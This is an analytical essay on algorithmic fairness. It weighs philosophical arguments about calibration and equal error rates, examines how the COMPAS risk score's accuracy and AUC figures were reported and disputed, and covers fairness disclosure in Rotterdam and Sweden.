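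1. If a perfectly fair predictor can fail a criterion, that criterion is not necessary for fairness.
2. A predictor that reports the known bias of each person's coin is perfectly fair.
3. This predictor can fail ten of the eleven criteria at once, even when base rates are equal.
4. So none of the ten is necessary for fairness.

In the example, each person receives a coin at random, labeled with its bias, which is its chance of landing heads. Each person is also assigned at random to room A or room B. The predictor must say whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and the labels are not a proxy for them because the rooms were filled at random. No other predictor can be expected to do as well.

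Room A has 12 people with coins marked 0.75 and 8 with coins marked 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins marked 0.6 and 10 with coins marked 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. In room A, 9 of the 12 coins marked 0.75 and 1 of the 8 marked 0.125 land heads. In room B, 6 of the 10 coins marked 0.6 and 4 of the 10 marked 0.4 do. Both rooms therefore have a base rate of 50%, but they differ on every other figure in the table.

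| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, people whose coin lands heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score, people whose coin lands tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictions of heads that prove right | 75% | 60% |
| Predictions of tails that prove right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
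| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Calibration is the only criterion met, and it cannot fail here because each score is the coin's true chance. The other measures differ between the rooms because any predictor makes more mistakes on coins whose chances are close to 0.5. Every coin in room B is like this, while most coins in room A are far from 0.5.

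The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues allows a score to meet calibration and both balance conditions when base rates are equal, but doing so in this example would be perverse. If we used the method of Pleiss and colleagues to make room A's average scores match room B's, we would have to ignore the coins of about 18 of the 20 people in room A and give each of those people a score of 0.5. This would help nobody in room B.

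Hedden anticipates the objection that coin predictions are trivially fair because nobody acts on them. He replies that anyone who says this already accepts that the predictor is fair, and that one could attach payoffs to the predictions without making anything unfair. He also rejects the weaker claim that failing a criterion always adds some unfairness, even if other considerations outweigh it, because if the coin predictor is perfectly fair, it has no unfairness to outweigh.

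He gives a second version to show that the argument does not depend on coins. Real people are scored for loan default or reoffending, each person's score equals their true probability, and the people are assigned to two rooms at random. The score may again fail all ten criteria. Injustice may have shaped people's characteristics, but the score is not unfair to anyone because of their room.

The coin example gives no positive reason to require calibration, so Hedden offers a separate one. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance for one group and a 50% chance for another, the same score would be different evidence for each group, and using it would seem to amount to treating people differently because of their group. He adds that fairness may require only that a score correspond to the same rate in every group, and that whether the rate also equals the score is a matter of accuracy.

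### Long's case against equal false positive rates

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what a wrongly labelled person could complain about. Any procedure that relies on predictions exposes people to a risk of error, and Long holds that a fair procedure gives proper weight to their interests through its choice of cutoff. The worse it is to detain someone needlessly, the higher the cutoff should be. If needless detention is equally bad for everyone, everyone should face the same cutoff.

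Calibration matters on this view because a miscalibrated score has the same effect as a hidden second cutoff. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and 60% for Black defendants, and judges who don't know this detain everyone who scores 8. They are then detaining Black defendants with a 60% risk when they would release white defendants with the same risk.

Long argues that unequal false positive rates involve no such difference in treatment. He imagines a teacher who grades papers from two discussion sections, where every paper deserves either an A or a B. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 a B. In both sections, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct, with 2 mistakes among 10 Bs in section 1 and 4 among 20 in section 2. The false positive rate, which is the share of A papers that got a B, is therefore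 10% in section 1 (2 of 20) and 40% in section 2 (4 of 10).

Filbert, who deserved an A, got a B in section 2 and complains that his section made him four times as likely to suffer this mistake. Long says Filbert can complain about his grade but not about his section, since the same teacher would have read the same paper in the same way in section 1. Long argues more generally that a higher false positive rate in your group gives you no reason to wish you belonged to the other group. Without such a reason, he argues, you have no complaint of unfair procedure, and if nobody in the group has such a complaint, the procedure is not unfair to them.

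The grader in Long's example is not quite calibrated. B grades are equally reliable in both sections, but A grades are right 90% of the time in section 1 and only 60% in section 2. Correcting this strengthens his point, because if both grades were right 80% of the time in both sections, the false positive rates would be about 7% and 47%.

If we hold Filbert's paper fixed, he has no reason to prefer section 1, because moving him changes nothing. But if we know only that he deserved an A, section 1 looks much safer. Luck aside, one grader can produce both error rates only if the A papers in section 2 were harder to tell apart from B papers. In a classroom, that difference is probably an accident. In Broward, Black defendants who were not rearrested had higher scores than white defendants who were not, which means their recorded characteristics looked more like those of people who are rearrested.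 A defender of equal error rates can accept everything Long says about Filbert and still ask why this was so.

Long's other main argument is that to equalise false positive rates, a deployer must raise the cutoff for the group with the higher base rate or lower it for the other group, whatever the label is for. He imagines an agency that gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would then mean a higher cutoff for Black defendants, and some of them would be refused money that equally risky white defendants received. In this example, false negatives are the mistakes that deprive people of money, but equalising their rate would also raise the cutoff for Black defendants or lower it for white ones, because in Broward the label missed a smaller share of rearrested Black defendants than of rearrested white ones.

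This is a strong objection to equalising error rates by moving cutoffs, but people who complain about unequal error rates can instead ask for better data about the group that suffers more errors. Pleiss and colleagues thought better data was the only meaningful improvement available for COMPAS. Long's view is compatible with this request, since he accepts that people can object to a calibrated procedure that exposes them to more risk of error than necessary.

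He also thinks that a high false positive rate can matter because of its consequences. If many people in one neighbourhood are jailed needlessly, each further case may do more damage than the last, which would justify a higher cutoff there. He does not conclude that COMPAS is fair either. If policing is biased, a judge who reads its scores as the risk of reoffending, rather than of rearrest, is using a miscalibrated score.

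### Whether people are like coins

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object to extending Hedden's coin example to risk scores in general. A coin's label describes only that coin, whereas a risk score applies to one person what a developer has learned from the records of similar people. Viganò and colleagues consider this difference morally important, so a fairness condition that does not apply to predictions about coins may still apply to the predictions that courts and lenders use.

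Hedden's second version, with real people in random rooms, answers part of this objection. But it assumes that every score equals the person's own true probability, which no developer working from other people's records can guarantee. The rooms are also still arbitrary. Hedden himself points out that room membership, unlike race, has no history of oppression and does not affect what people are like. He adds that real groups with equal base rates probably have similar spreads of risk, unlike his two rooms.

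The claim that equal error rates are necessary for every fair prediction still fails, because one counterexample is enough to refute it. The coin example does not refute the narrower claim that they are necessary when the groups are races in an unequal society and the predictions rest on other people's records. But anyone who makes that claim needs a separate argument for it.

### Whether calibration is any better off

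Other critics question calibration, the one criterion that Hedden does not reject, rather than his coin example. In *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, Lippert-Rasmussen compares risk scores with ordinary hiring. Suppose, for illustration, that a manager rates job applicants as strong or weak, and that 80% of the women rated strong go on to do well but only 75% of the men. Few people would conclude from this alone that the manager was unfair to anyone. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that a lack of calibration does not entail unfair bias in such settings and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. He concludes that calibration is not necessary for algorithmic fairness either. One could reply that we have been too relaxed about hiring, where hardly anyone keeps the records that would reveal such a pattern. Either way, a defender of calibration has to explain why the standard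 should be stricter for software.

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that whether unequal error rates are unfair depends on who uses the score and for what. They treat unfairness as wrongful discrimination and use a definition of discrimination from Lippert-Rasmussen. Under that definition, in the cases they consider, a practice discriminates only if it leaves one socially important group worse off than another.

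In the first case, Ann and Bob use film recommendations that state the chance that they will enjoy each film. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. A film they have probability p of liking is worth 2p − 1 on average, so they should watch it if p is above 0.5. Ann's scores are calibrated, so if all values of p are equally common, she gains an average of 0.25 per recommendation. Bob makes worse choices because he trusts scores that are not calibrated. If they overstated his chances by 0.2, for example, he would watch every film with a true chance above 0.3, and his average gain would fall to 0.21. If the system makes this kind of mistake for men in general, it discriminates against them.

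Equal error rates would not protect Bob. Men and women might watch the same number of films they should have skipped, but each of the men's films might have had a 10% chance of pleasing them, compared with 40% for the women's. Each mistake would then make the men worse off by 0.8 on average and the women by 0.2.

In the second case, a judge decides on parole for men and women whose base rates differ. The judge has calibrated scores but uses a different cutoff for each sex so that the error rates match. The resulting labels are not equally reliable for men and women. Loi and Heitz assume that prisoners are harmed only if they are kept in prison when they would not have reoffended. The average harm among prisoners who would not reoffend is then the false positive rate, which is equal for both sexes. Neither group is worse off, so there is no discrimination on their definition.

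The judge case shows less than it may seem to, because its labels fail predictive parity while the underlying scores remain calibrated. The result also depends on averaging the harm over people who would not reoffend. With Broward's base rates and a false positive rate of 23.5% for both races, 11% of all Black defendants and 14% of all white defendants would be wrongly labelled higher risk, so the average harm across all defendants in each group would again differ. Loi and Heitz accept that other ways of measuring harm might lead to other fairness requirements.

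Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes a common argument for calibration, that it makes a score mean the same thing whatever a person's group. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them and not for others. Hu imagines eight groups of equal size, all of whose members have a score of 8.

| Race and age | Event rate, men | Event rate, women |
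|---|---|---|
| Black, 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, 20 | 90% | 70% |

In this table, the event occurs for 80% of both Black and white people, and for 80% of both 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds. The score therefore corresponds to the same rate across races and ages, but to 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is white, female and 20 years old. Her score of 8 corresponds to a rate of 80% if we classify her as white, 67.5% if we classify her as a woman, and 70% if we use all three facts. A person belongs to many classes with different rates, and the rates don't determine which class to use. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem.

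A developer can calibrate a score for more and more groups, but cannot calibrate an imperfect score for all of them, because one can always define a group of only those people for whom the prediction was wrong. Hu adds that a judge who knew the right class for each defendant could look up the rate for that class and would not need the assurance that calibration is supposed to give.

A defender could make the weaker claim that Black and white defendants with the same score have the same risk on average. Hu accepts that this can be true but calls it "cold comfort" to the person being judged. Her objection also applies to Hedden's idea of unfairness in virtue of group membership. If Emily's score is wrong, we cannot tell from the statistics whether it is wrong because she is a woman, because she is 20 or for some other reason.

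The problem does not arise in Hedden's rooms or Long's sections because each person in those examples belongs to only one group. Hu allows that calibration may help to uncover other kinds of unfairness, but her argument removes much of the advantage it was supposed to have over equal error rates. Her argument does not support equal error rates, however, since they are also facts about groups.

### Reasons to care about errors

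One can argue that error rates matter to fairness without claiming that fairness always requires them to be equal. Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that equally reliable scores matter mainly for what a judge should believe, whereas fairness also concerns what the judge does. She looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. If a procedure tends to err towards detention for one group and towards release for another, it may be giving less weight to the harm of needless detention for the first group.

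In Broward the ratio was 1.60 for Black defendants and 0.49 for white defendants, a more than threefold difference. A stricter cutoff does not remove the difference. When Flores and colleagues counted only the high band as higher risk, both ratios fell well below 1, but the ratio for Black defendants was still about 3.6 times that for white defendants.

This ratio can differ between groups even if nobody weighed the errors differently. The coin predictor uses the same cutoff in both rooms, and so gives each kind of error the same weight in both, but its ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. As Hedden notes, Hellman regards an unequal ratio as possible evidence of unfairness, not unfairness in itself, so the coin example does not refute her.

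In *Algorithmic Fairness and Resentment*, Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King also consider how a decision-maker weighs errors. They hold that fairness depends on how much the decision-maker cares about people in different groups relative to one another, and that unequal concern leads to different cutoffs. Their view is closer to Long's than to ProPublica's. ProPublica applied one cutoff to everyone in Broward, so a critic who shares Babic and Johnson King's view would have to look for unequal concern elsewhere, such as in how judges treated defendants with the same score.

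In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a model can deserve moral criticism because it performs worse for a group that is already disadvantaged, whatever decisions follow from its predictions. The predictor in the coin example is wrong about 40% of the people in room B and 20% of those in room A without any injustice. This is consistent with their view, because room B is not a disadvantaged group and nobody could have predicted its coins any better. Developers of real risk scores have neither excuse. Their scores are never the best possible predictors, and the developers choose which data to collect and how much accuracy to accept for each group.

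The Broward figures give this complaint some support. Overall accuracy was only about three percentage points lower for Black defendants, but the likelihood ratios show that the higher-risk label was considerably less informative about them. The counts do not show whether better data would have closed this gap.

### Fairness in the decisions around the score

*On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness* separates systematic errors in predictions about a group from the unjust distribution of benefits or burdens by decisions based on those predictions. Many accounts conflate these two faults, but they need different remedies. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, goes further and argues that the search for a fair score distracts from the unjust circumstances surrounding the score.

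Green considers a perfect risk score, which would make no errors and so would meet both calibration and equal error rates. In Broward it would have labelled 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants higher risk, because those were the rearrest rates. If judges detain the people it labels higher risk, they will detain a larger share of Black defendants, who can lose their jobs and become more likely to be convicted as a result. Green attributes the difference in risk to past and present discrimination, not only to biased policing. He argues that a court using the perfect score would be punishing people for conditions that society had imposed on them.

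He therefore recommends that governments narrow the difference in risk before the decision, through education, welfare and affordable housing, or by repealing laws that made minor conduct criminal in order to control minorities. He also recommends making a high score less damaging. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and reoffending did not rise. Some programmes respond to high risk with practical support instead of jail. Software can also support such reforms, as in states that use it to clear old criminal records.

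The theorems still hold under these measures, but less depends on them, because a false positive matters far less if it leads to an offer of help with housing. Green also accepts the usual fairness metrics where group differences do not come from social hierarchy and the decision does not make hierarchy worse.

Hedden agrees with part of this. He compares risk scores to a congestion charge, which takes a larger share of a poor driver's income. A city could exempt poor drivers, but it may do better to charge everyone and cut taxes for low earners. Similarly, he says, the best response to an unjust outcome may be to leave the score alone and change something else, such as the cutoffs or the wider social conditions. He accepts that this may be impossible in practice. A company that sells scores cannot reform criminal law, so in some cases it has good reason to modify a fair score or stop using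 it.

### What each position implies for a deployer

In Hedden's view, unequal error rates alone do not show that a deployer that keeps calibration has given up any fairness. But Hedden concedes that a failed criterion may be evidence of unfairness, such as a score's reliance on group membership or a close substitute for it. The strength of that evidence depends on the base rates and on how many clear and close cases each group contains. In Broward, the difference in base rates accounts for only part of the gap in false positive rates. A deployer that denies giving up any fairness would still need to explain the rest, and nobody can ask for that explanation without seeing the error rates.

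Long would look at the cutoff. If a court uses one cutoff for everyone and needless detention harms everyone equally, he sees no loss of fairness in unequal false positive rates. If detention does more harm to Black defendants and their families, as he thinks there are many reasons to believe, the single cutoff may itself be unfair. Babic and Johnson King would also want to know how the deployer weighed the two kinds of error. So would Hellman, but Hellman would take an unequal ratio of error rates as a reason to ask. Lazar and Stone see a loss if the score works worse for a disadvantaged group, especially if the developer could have prevented it.

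If Loi and Heitz are right, nobody can tell from a score alone whether failing a fairness criterion is a loss of fairness. Using a score in a parole hearing might wrong people even if using the same score to offer drug treatment would not. The deployer knows how it uses the score, but the developer may not.

Hu's argument affects which fairness criteria a deployer can claim to have kept. A court that says its score is calibrated by race has not said whether it is calibrated by sex or age, or for young Black women in particular. For Green, a statement about criteria would leave out the most important choice, the decision to jail people because of a prediction.

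## What reports of overall accuracy leave out

A deployer can explain unequal error rates only if someone has measured them. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin and colleagues cited two earlier evaluations of COMPAS, one by the developer's researchers and one by New York State. Each had a headline figure of about 70%, which ProPublica presented as the score's accuracy, and neither gave error rates by race. A critic could say that the evaluators used one reassuring number to hide a choice between fairness criteria, but whether that criticism is justified depends on what the number measured and what the evaluators knew.

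### Similar accuracy from opposite errors

Overall accuracy is one minus the share of people about whom the prediction was wrong. In a group with base rate p, false negatives make up p × FNR of everyone and false positives make up (1 − p) × FPR, so

accuracy = 1 − [p × FNR + (1 − p) × FPR].

Two groups can have the same overall accuracy even if their error rates are very different. Suppose both groups have a base rate of 50%. The first has a false positive rate of 60% and no false negatives, while the second has no false positives and a false negative rate of 60%. Accuracy is 70% in both groups, but all the errors in the first are false alarms and all the errors in the second are missed cases.

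The Broward counts show a milder version of the same thing.

| Share of all defendants in the group | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 21.8% | 14.2% |
| False negatives | 14.4% | 18.8% |
| All errors | 36.2% | 33.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% |

False positives make up 60% of the errors about Black defendants (805 of 1,337) and 43% of the errors about white defendants (349 of 810). Angwin and colleagues wrote that COMPAS made mistakes about the two groups "at roughly the same rate but in very different ways".

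If the label had had the same error rates for Black defendants as for white defendants, its accuracy for Black defendants would barely have changed, from 63.8% to 64.1%. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures, 64% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants, could not have told whether the false positive rates were the same or 21 percentage points apart.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the base rate. In Broward, 60.6% of white defendants were not rearrested, so labelling every white defendant lower risk would have been right 60.6% of the time. COMPAS improved on that by only about six points. For Black defendants, the best blanket rule is to label everyone higher risk, which would have been right 51.4% of the time, and COMPAS improved on that by about 12 points. COMPAS was therefore less accurate for Black defendants but improved more on a blanket guess for them, although the likelihood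 ratios show that its label was less informative about them.

### What an AUC measures

Evaluators of risk scores usually report a different figure, the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen person for whom the event occurs has a higher score than a randomly chosen person for whom it does not, with ties counting half. A score with no information has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks everyone correctly has an AUC of 1. The curve plots the share of people for whom the event occurs who score above the cutoff against the false positive rate, at every possible cutoff. The area under it therefore combines all cutoffs and does not describe the one that a court uses.

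When analysts compute the AUC separately by race, they compare each defendant only with others of the same race. If a developer added two points to every Black defendant's score, and the scale had room for the increase, the ranking of Black defendants would stay the same, so their AUC would too. But more of them would be above any fixed cutoff, so their false positive rate would rise and their false negative rate would fall.

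The Broward scores have a similar pattern, although nobody added points to them. Hamilton (2019), in *Debating Algorithmic Fairness*, calculated average scores for the 5,278 Black and white defendants in the smaller version of ProPublica's data. Black defendants averaged 6.24 if they were rearrested and 4.22 if they were not. White defendants averaged 4.72 and 2.94. The two averages are about two points apart in each group, but both are more than a point higher for Black defendants. Black defendants who were not rearrested scored, on average, only half a point below white defendants who were.

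The higher-risk label provides an exact example. For a label with two levels, the AUC is one half plus half the difference between the share of rearrested people who have the label and the share of other people who have it:

- Black defendants: 0.5 + (0.720 − 0.448) / 2 = 0.636
- White defendants: 0.5 + (0.523 − 0.235) / 2 = 0.644

The AUCs for Black and white defendants both round to 0.64. The true positive rate and the false positive rate are each about 20 points higher for Black defendants, so the difference between the two rates is nearly the same for both groups. Two groups can therefore have equal AUCs even when one has nearly twice the false positive rate of the other, as happened in Broward County.

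### The studies of 2009 and 2012

*Evaluating the Predictive Validity of the Compas Risk and Needs Assessment System* (Brennan, Dieterich and Ehret, 2009) tested the score on 2,328 people who were awaiting sentence or starting probation. Brennan was Northpointe's co-founder. The AUCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.80 across subpopulations and three definitions of reoffending, and most were above 0.70.

Angwin and colleagues summarised the study as finding "an accuracy rate of 68 percent", with 67% for Black men and 69% for white men. In the companion article on methods, Larson and colleagues called the same figures concordance, a measure closely related to the AUC and used in studies that follow people over time. A concordance of 68% means that the score correctly ranks the risk of two randomly chosen people about 68% of the time, not that 68% of predictions were right. Larson and colleagues also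 quoted the study's rule of thumb that 0.70 or more is satisfactory and 0.60 to 0.70 is low to moderate.

New York's evaluation was much larger. Lansing (2012), in *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study*, followed 16,303 people whom 56 county departments had placed on probation in 2009, and counted any new felony or misdemeanour arrest within two years. Lansing worked for the state agency that had developed this version of COMPAS together with Northpointe. She set five requirements for the scale:

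- Each of the ten scores should cover about a tenth of the cases.
- Rearrest rates should rise steadily from one score to the next.
- They should rise substantially from the low band to the medium band, and again to the high band.
- Actual rearrest rates should be close to the predicted ones at every score.
- The AUC should be near 0.70 or above.

The scale met all five. Rearrest rates rose from 9.1% at a score of 1 to 64.1% at a score of 10, and the AUC was 0.71. Angwin and colleagues reported the AUC as a finding that the tool was "71 percent accurate".

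Lansing did not publish a share of correct predictions, but readers can calculate one from her figures for the three bands. The result depends on the cutoff.

| Rule for the higher-risk label, New York | False positive rate | False negative rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and high bands | 53% | 18% | 59% |
| High band only | 24% | 46% | 69% |
| Nobody | 0% | 100% | 66% |

With ProPublica's cutoff, the label would have been right 59% of the time, less often than if the state had labelled nobody. The scale still has some use, because it separates people whose chance of rearrest is 9% from people whose chance is 64%. But the AUC of 0.71 applies to the first two rows alike and is consistent with a false positive rate of either 24% or 53%.

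Lansing did check whether the scale worked for particular groups. She looked at age, because it has long been a strong predictor of rearrest, and at two kinds of conviction. The rearrest rate was 40.9% for ordinary criminal offences and 15.9% for traffic offences, which were mostly drink-driving. The scale somewhat underestimated the risk of people aged 16 to 18 and substantially overestimated it from the mid-forties onwards. It also overestimated the risk of some traffic offenders and underestimated that of some ordinary offenders, although the AUC was 0.68 in both groups. New York's own evaluation therefore showed that the same score could correspond to different rearrest rates in two groups with equal AUCs. Lansing reported the problem and wrote that the state would correct it.

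She did not make the same comparison by race. Her table of case characteristics lists sex, age, type of conviction and seriousness of the charge, but not race.

### Whether the evaluators hid a choice

The evaluators could not have chosen between fairness criteria without knowing of an alternative to the measures they used, but an alternative was available. Larson and colleagues describe a 2006 study in which Kevin Whiteacre, who worked for the Salvation Army's correctional programme, examined 532 men in a work-release programme. He found that a rival tool, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, had incorrectly classified 42.7% of the African American men as high risk, against 27.7% of the white men. Whiteacre urged prisons and probation agencies to check their own scores with a simple table of predictions against outcomes, a method that ProPublica later borrowed for Broward. An evaluator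 in 2009 or 2012 could have made the same kind of table.

There is little sign that anyone considered this and decided against it. The proofs that equal error rates conflict with calibration in risk scores came only in 2016, although researchers on educational tests had found similar conflicts decades earlier. New York also meant its low band to contain 40% of cases and its medium and high bands 30% each, regardless of the resulting errors, which suggests that nobody was weighing false positives against false negatives.

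A more likely explanation is habit. Hamilton describes the standard check for bias in psychological and educational testing, which the American Psychological Association endorses. An analyst predicts the outcome from the test score, then adds the person's group, and then adds a term that lets the score count for more in one group than in the other. If neither addition makes a difference, a given score predicts the same outcome in both groups. This is close to calibration within groups and doesn't involve error rates. Someone trained to check for bias this way could omit error rates without thinking of them as a measure of fairness. Chouldechova points out that a score can be free of bias in the testers' sense and still have an unequal impact, depending on how and where people use it.

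But this defence assumes that the evaluators checked calibration by race, and it seems they did not. By Angwin and colleagues' account, the 2009 study compared Black and white men only on the predictive figure, which concerns ranking. Lansing tested calibration for all probationers together, and then by age and type of conviction. Neither study measured calibration or error rates by race, so neither could have shown that equal error rates were given up to keep COMPAS calibrated across races.

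New York said the study was meant only to test whether the tool had been properly calibrated to the state's probation population. Lansing's list of requirements supports this, since four of the five concern what she called the scale's effectiveness, or calibration, and a study of calibration doesn't need false positive rates. The explanation is a weaker reason for leaving out race. Lansing examined offenders by type of conviction because the two types had very different rearrest rates and the formula did not allow for the difference. If Black and white probationers in New York also had different rearrest rates, as defendants in Broward did, the same reasoning would have applied to race. Her findings on age also showed that a scale can closely match overall rearrest rates and still be wrong about a subgroup.

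The state was not unusual. Larson and colleagues cite a 2013 review of 19 risk assessment tools by Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh, who found that most had been tested in only one or two American studies, frequently by the tools' own developers. Desmarais told ProPublica that she could not find substantial research on whether the scores were racially biased. The summary of *An Analysis of Prisoner Reentry and Parole Risk Using COMPAS*, a larger study of 91,334 California parolees, likewise reports overall accuracy as its main result, with an AUC of 0.70 for any rearrest.

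The omissions were real, but it is harder to show that they misled anyone about race. Nobody could work out error rates by race from Lansing's figures, but she did not claim that the scale was racially fair, and she explained how to interpret an AUC. The word "accuracy" clearly did mislead people. Lansing called the scale "predictively accurate" based on its AUC, and reporters who had spent months on the subject turned 0.71 into "71 percent accurate". A judge or county official with less time would probably have made the same mistake, and might also have read 67% for Black men and 69% for white men as evidence that the score's errors affected both groups almost equally. Whether any official did reason that way is unknown. Angwin and colleagues looked beyond these figures and measured the errors themselves.

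For the 2009 and 2012 studies, the evidence fits a failure to check whether errors differed by race, encouraged by a professional custom that did not require evaluators to check. The charge of hiding a choice is therefore too strong. The practical effect was the same for a Black defendant whom the score wrongly marked as higher risk, because no published figure would have helped a lawyer show that such mistakes were more common for Black people.

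### Northpointe's claim of "accuracy equity"

By July 2016 Northpointe could no longer claim that nobody had raised the question. In its reply to ProPublica, the company reported an AUC of 0.69 for both Black and white defendants and concluded that COMPAS was "equally accurate for blacks and whites". It called this property "accuracy equity" and included the term in its paper's title, alongside predictive parity.

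The claim is correct if "accurate" means that the score ranks people equally well within each group. It is not quite correct in the ordinary sense of the word, because with the cutoff that both sides used, predictions were right about three percentage points less often for Black defendants, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Equal AUCs also don't answer ProPublica's complaint, because AUC measures how well the score ranks people and the complaint was about which errors resulted from the label.

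However, Northpointe printed the classification tables, including the unequal false positive rates, and argued openly that a fair score should not be expected to equalise them. Readers could see which criterion the company had rejected and why, and could disagree, which neither of the earlier studies had made possible. The weakness was in the title, which named two kinds of equality that COMPAS had achieved but not the one it lacked.

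Hamilton, a legal scholar and criminologist, examined how both sides argued and concluded that each had emphasised the definitions of fairness that suited it. She concentrated on Northpointe because it owned the product. Her sharpest criticism is that the company dismissed error rates as useless to a practitioner yet relied on the AUC, which is built entirely from those rates. This is inconsistent about usefulness, since a judge deciding one defendant's case has no more use for the chance of ranking a random pair correctly than for a false positive rate. But Northpointe could still reject equal error rates as a test of fairness, because one can use the rates at all cutoffs to measure ranking and still deny that they should match across groups at any particular cutoff.

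She also accuses Northpointe of contradicting itself by writing that error rates do not take the base rate into account and, elsewhere, that they change when the base rate changes. Both statements can be true. The calculation of a false positive rate uses only people who were not rearrested, so it does not include the base rate. But groups with higher base rates tend to have higher scores, even among people who were not rearrested, so their false positive rates are often higher too.

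Two of Hamilton's other findings are more damaging. She searched Northpointe's public documents and found no earlier use of "Model Errors" and "Target Population Errors", the terms the company used to distinguish the rates it rejected from the ones it preferred. She also found that in its 2017 guide for practitioners, the company described similar error rates across groups in a California county as "evidence of model error fairness". A year earlier, it had told ProPublica that it was wrong to use these rates as evidence of bias. Equal error rates may be welcome even where they are not required, but a company that chooses its criterion after seeing the results can always report success.

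ProPublica was selective too. Northpointe complained that it had not compared false positive rates with true positive rates, the share of rearrested people who had been labeled higher-risk. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that this comparison would "not offer additional insight into the question at hand". The comparison would have shown that 72% of rearrested Black defendants had the higher-risk label, against 52% of rearrested white ones, so the group with the higher false positive rate also had fewer missed cases. ProPublica had not hidden this, since it printed the false negative rates, and subtracting them from 100% gives the true positive rates. It had also reported that higher-risk labels were right about equally often for both races. As in Northpointe's paper, the unwelcome figures were in the text but not in the headline.

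Hamilton then ran the testing profession's check. Northpointe had called it the standard way to test for race effects but, Hamilton says, had not run it. Among defendants with the same score, Black defendants had 1.14 times the odds of rearrest of white defendants, a statistically significant difference. Flores and colleagues had found a smaller difference, which was not significant, after also adjusting for age and sex. By this standard, COMPAS was slightly biased because it underestimated the risk of Black defendants. Hamilton also tested the racial differences in how often higher-risk and lower-risk labels proved right, which Northpointe had called slight. Both differences were statistically significant in her sample, so she concluded that COMPAS lacked predictive parity as well.

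Another measure pointed the opposite way. Hamilton repeated ProPublica's comparison of labels with arrests and treated the result as a calibration failure that is harsher on Black defendants. But that comparison does not test whether a given score corresponds to the same likelihood of arrest in both groups. It also shows no over-labelling of Black defendants if only the high band counts as higher risk.

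An analyst could therefore honestly report from the same data that COMPAS ranked both races equally well, that it underestimated the risk of Black defendants, or that it wrongly flagged them far more often than white defendants. A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether any of these statements is true.

### Equal AUCs and untrained predictors

Defenders of COMPAS continued to cite its AUC after 2016. *Recidivism and the Failure of AUC*, an article on the teaching site Statistics.com, uses the dispute as a warning to students. It compares the unequal error rates ProPublica reported with the defence by Flores and colleagues, who relied partly on an overall AUC of 0.71.

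Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, questioned whether COMPAS's accuracy was worth much. They found that the software was no more accurate and no fairer than people with little or no experience of criminal justice. A simple formula with two inputs also matched its accuracy. The finding on fairness is unsurprising, because the impossibility theorems apply to any imperfect prediction, whoever makes it. But the comparison weakens one common argument for tolerating unequal error rates, that we must accept them to get better predictions than people could make unaided. If untrained people do as well, the deployer has to justify the errors by some other benefit, such as speed or consistency.

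The company, by then called equivant, disputed the comparison. It said the researchers had overstated the number of inputs and had probably built and tested the two-input formula on the same data, which would make the formula look better than it was. It also argued that a crowd was a strong competitor, because pooling many people's guesses is a well-known way to improve predictions. The last two are reasonable objections to the claim that COMPAS adds nothing, though by making the argument about crowds, equivant conceded that a crowd of amateurs can keep up with COMPAS.

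equivant went on to present the result as good news. Equal accuracy, it wrote, was further confirmation that COMPAS "matches the increasingly accepted AUC standard of 0.70". That statement moves from the share of correct predictions to the ranking of pairs, as ProPublica had done in the other direction. Dressel and Farid had made a claim about fairness as well as accuracy, and the company's response mentions neither race nor false positives.

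## What a criterion disclosure would have to say

A criterion disclosure is a public statement of which fairness criterion a score fails, by how much, which group the failure disadvantages, and why. Northpointe's reply to ProPublica came close, since the company published the unequal error rates and argued for its own criterion. But Northpointe did not decide how Broward used the score, and it replied only after reporters had measured the errors.

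### Four things a deployer can publish

A deployer can publish the formula behind a score, the error figures for each group, the name of the fairness criterion the score fails, and the reason for accepting that failure. People who ask for transparency often have all four in mind, but a deployer can publish any of the first three without the next.

Rotterdam disclosed its risk model but no figures comparing the model's results across groups. The city used the model to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations, and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent two years trying to get the code, model file and training data. Rotterdam eventually agreed to share the model and, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023), handed over the training data by accident. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged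 vulnerable groups, so it had no such figures to publish and the reporters had to look for bias themselves.

Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* recounts that Sweden's social insurance agency refused to release the code or input variables of a model it applied to people claiming benefits, although a supervisory authority had already published aggregate fairness results. People can therefore learn whom a score gets wrong without knowing how it works, as ProPublica did with COMPAS without having its weights.

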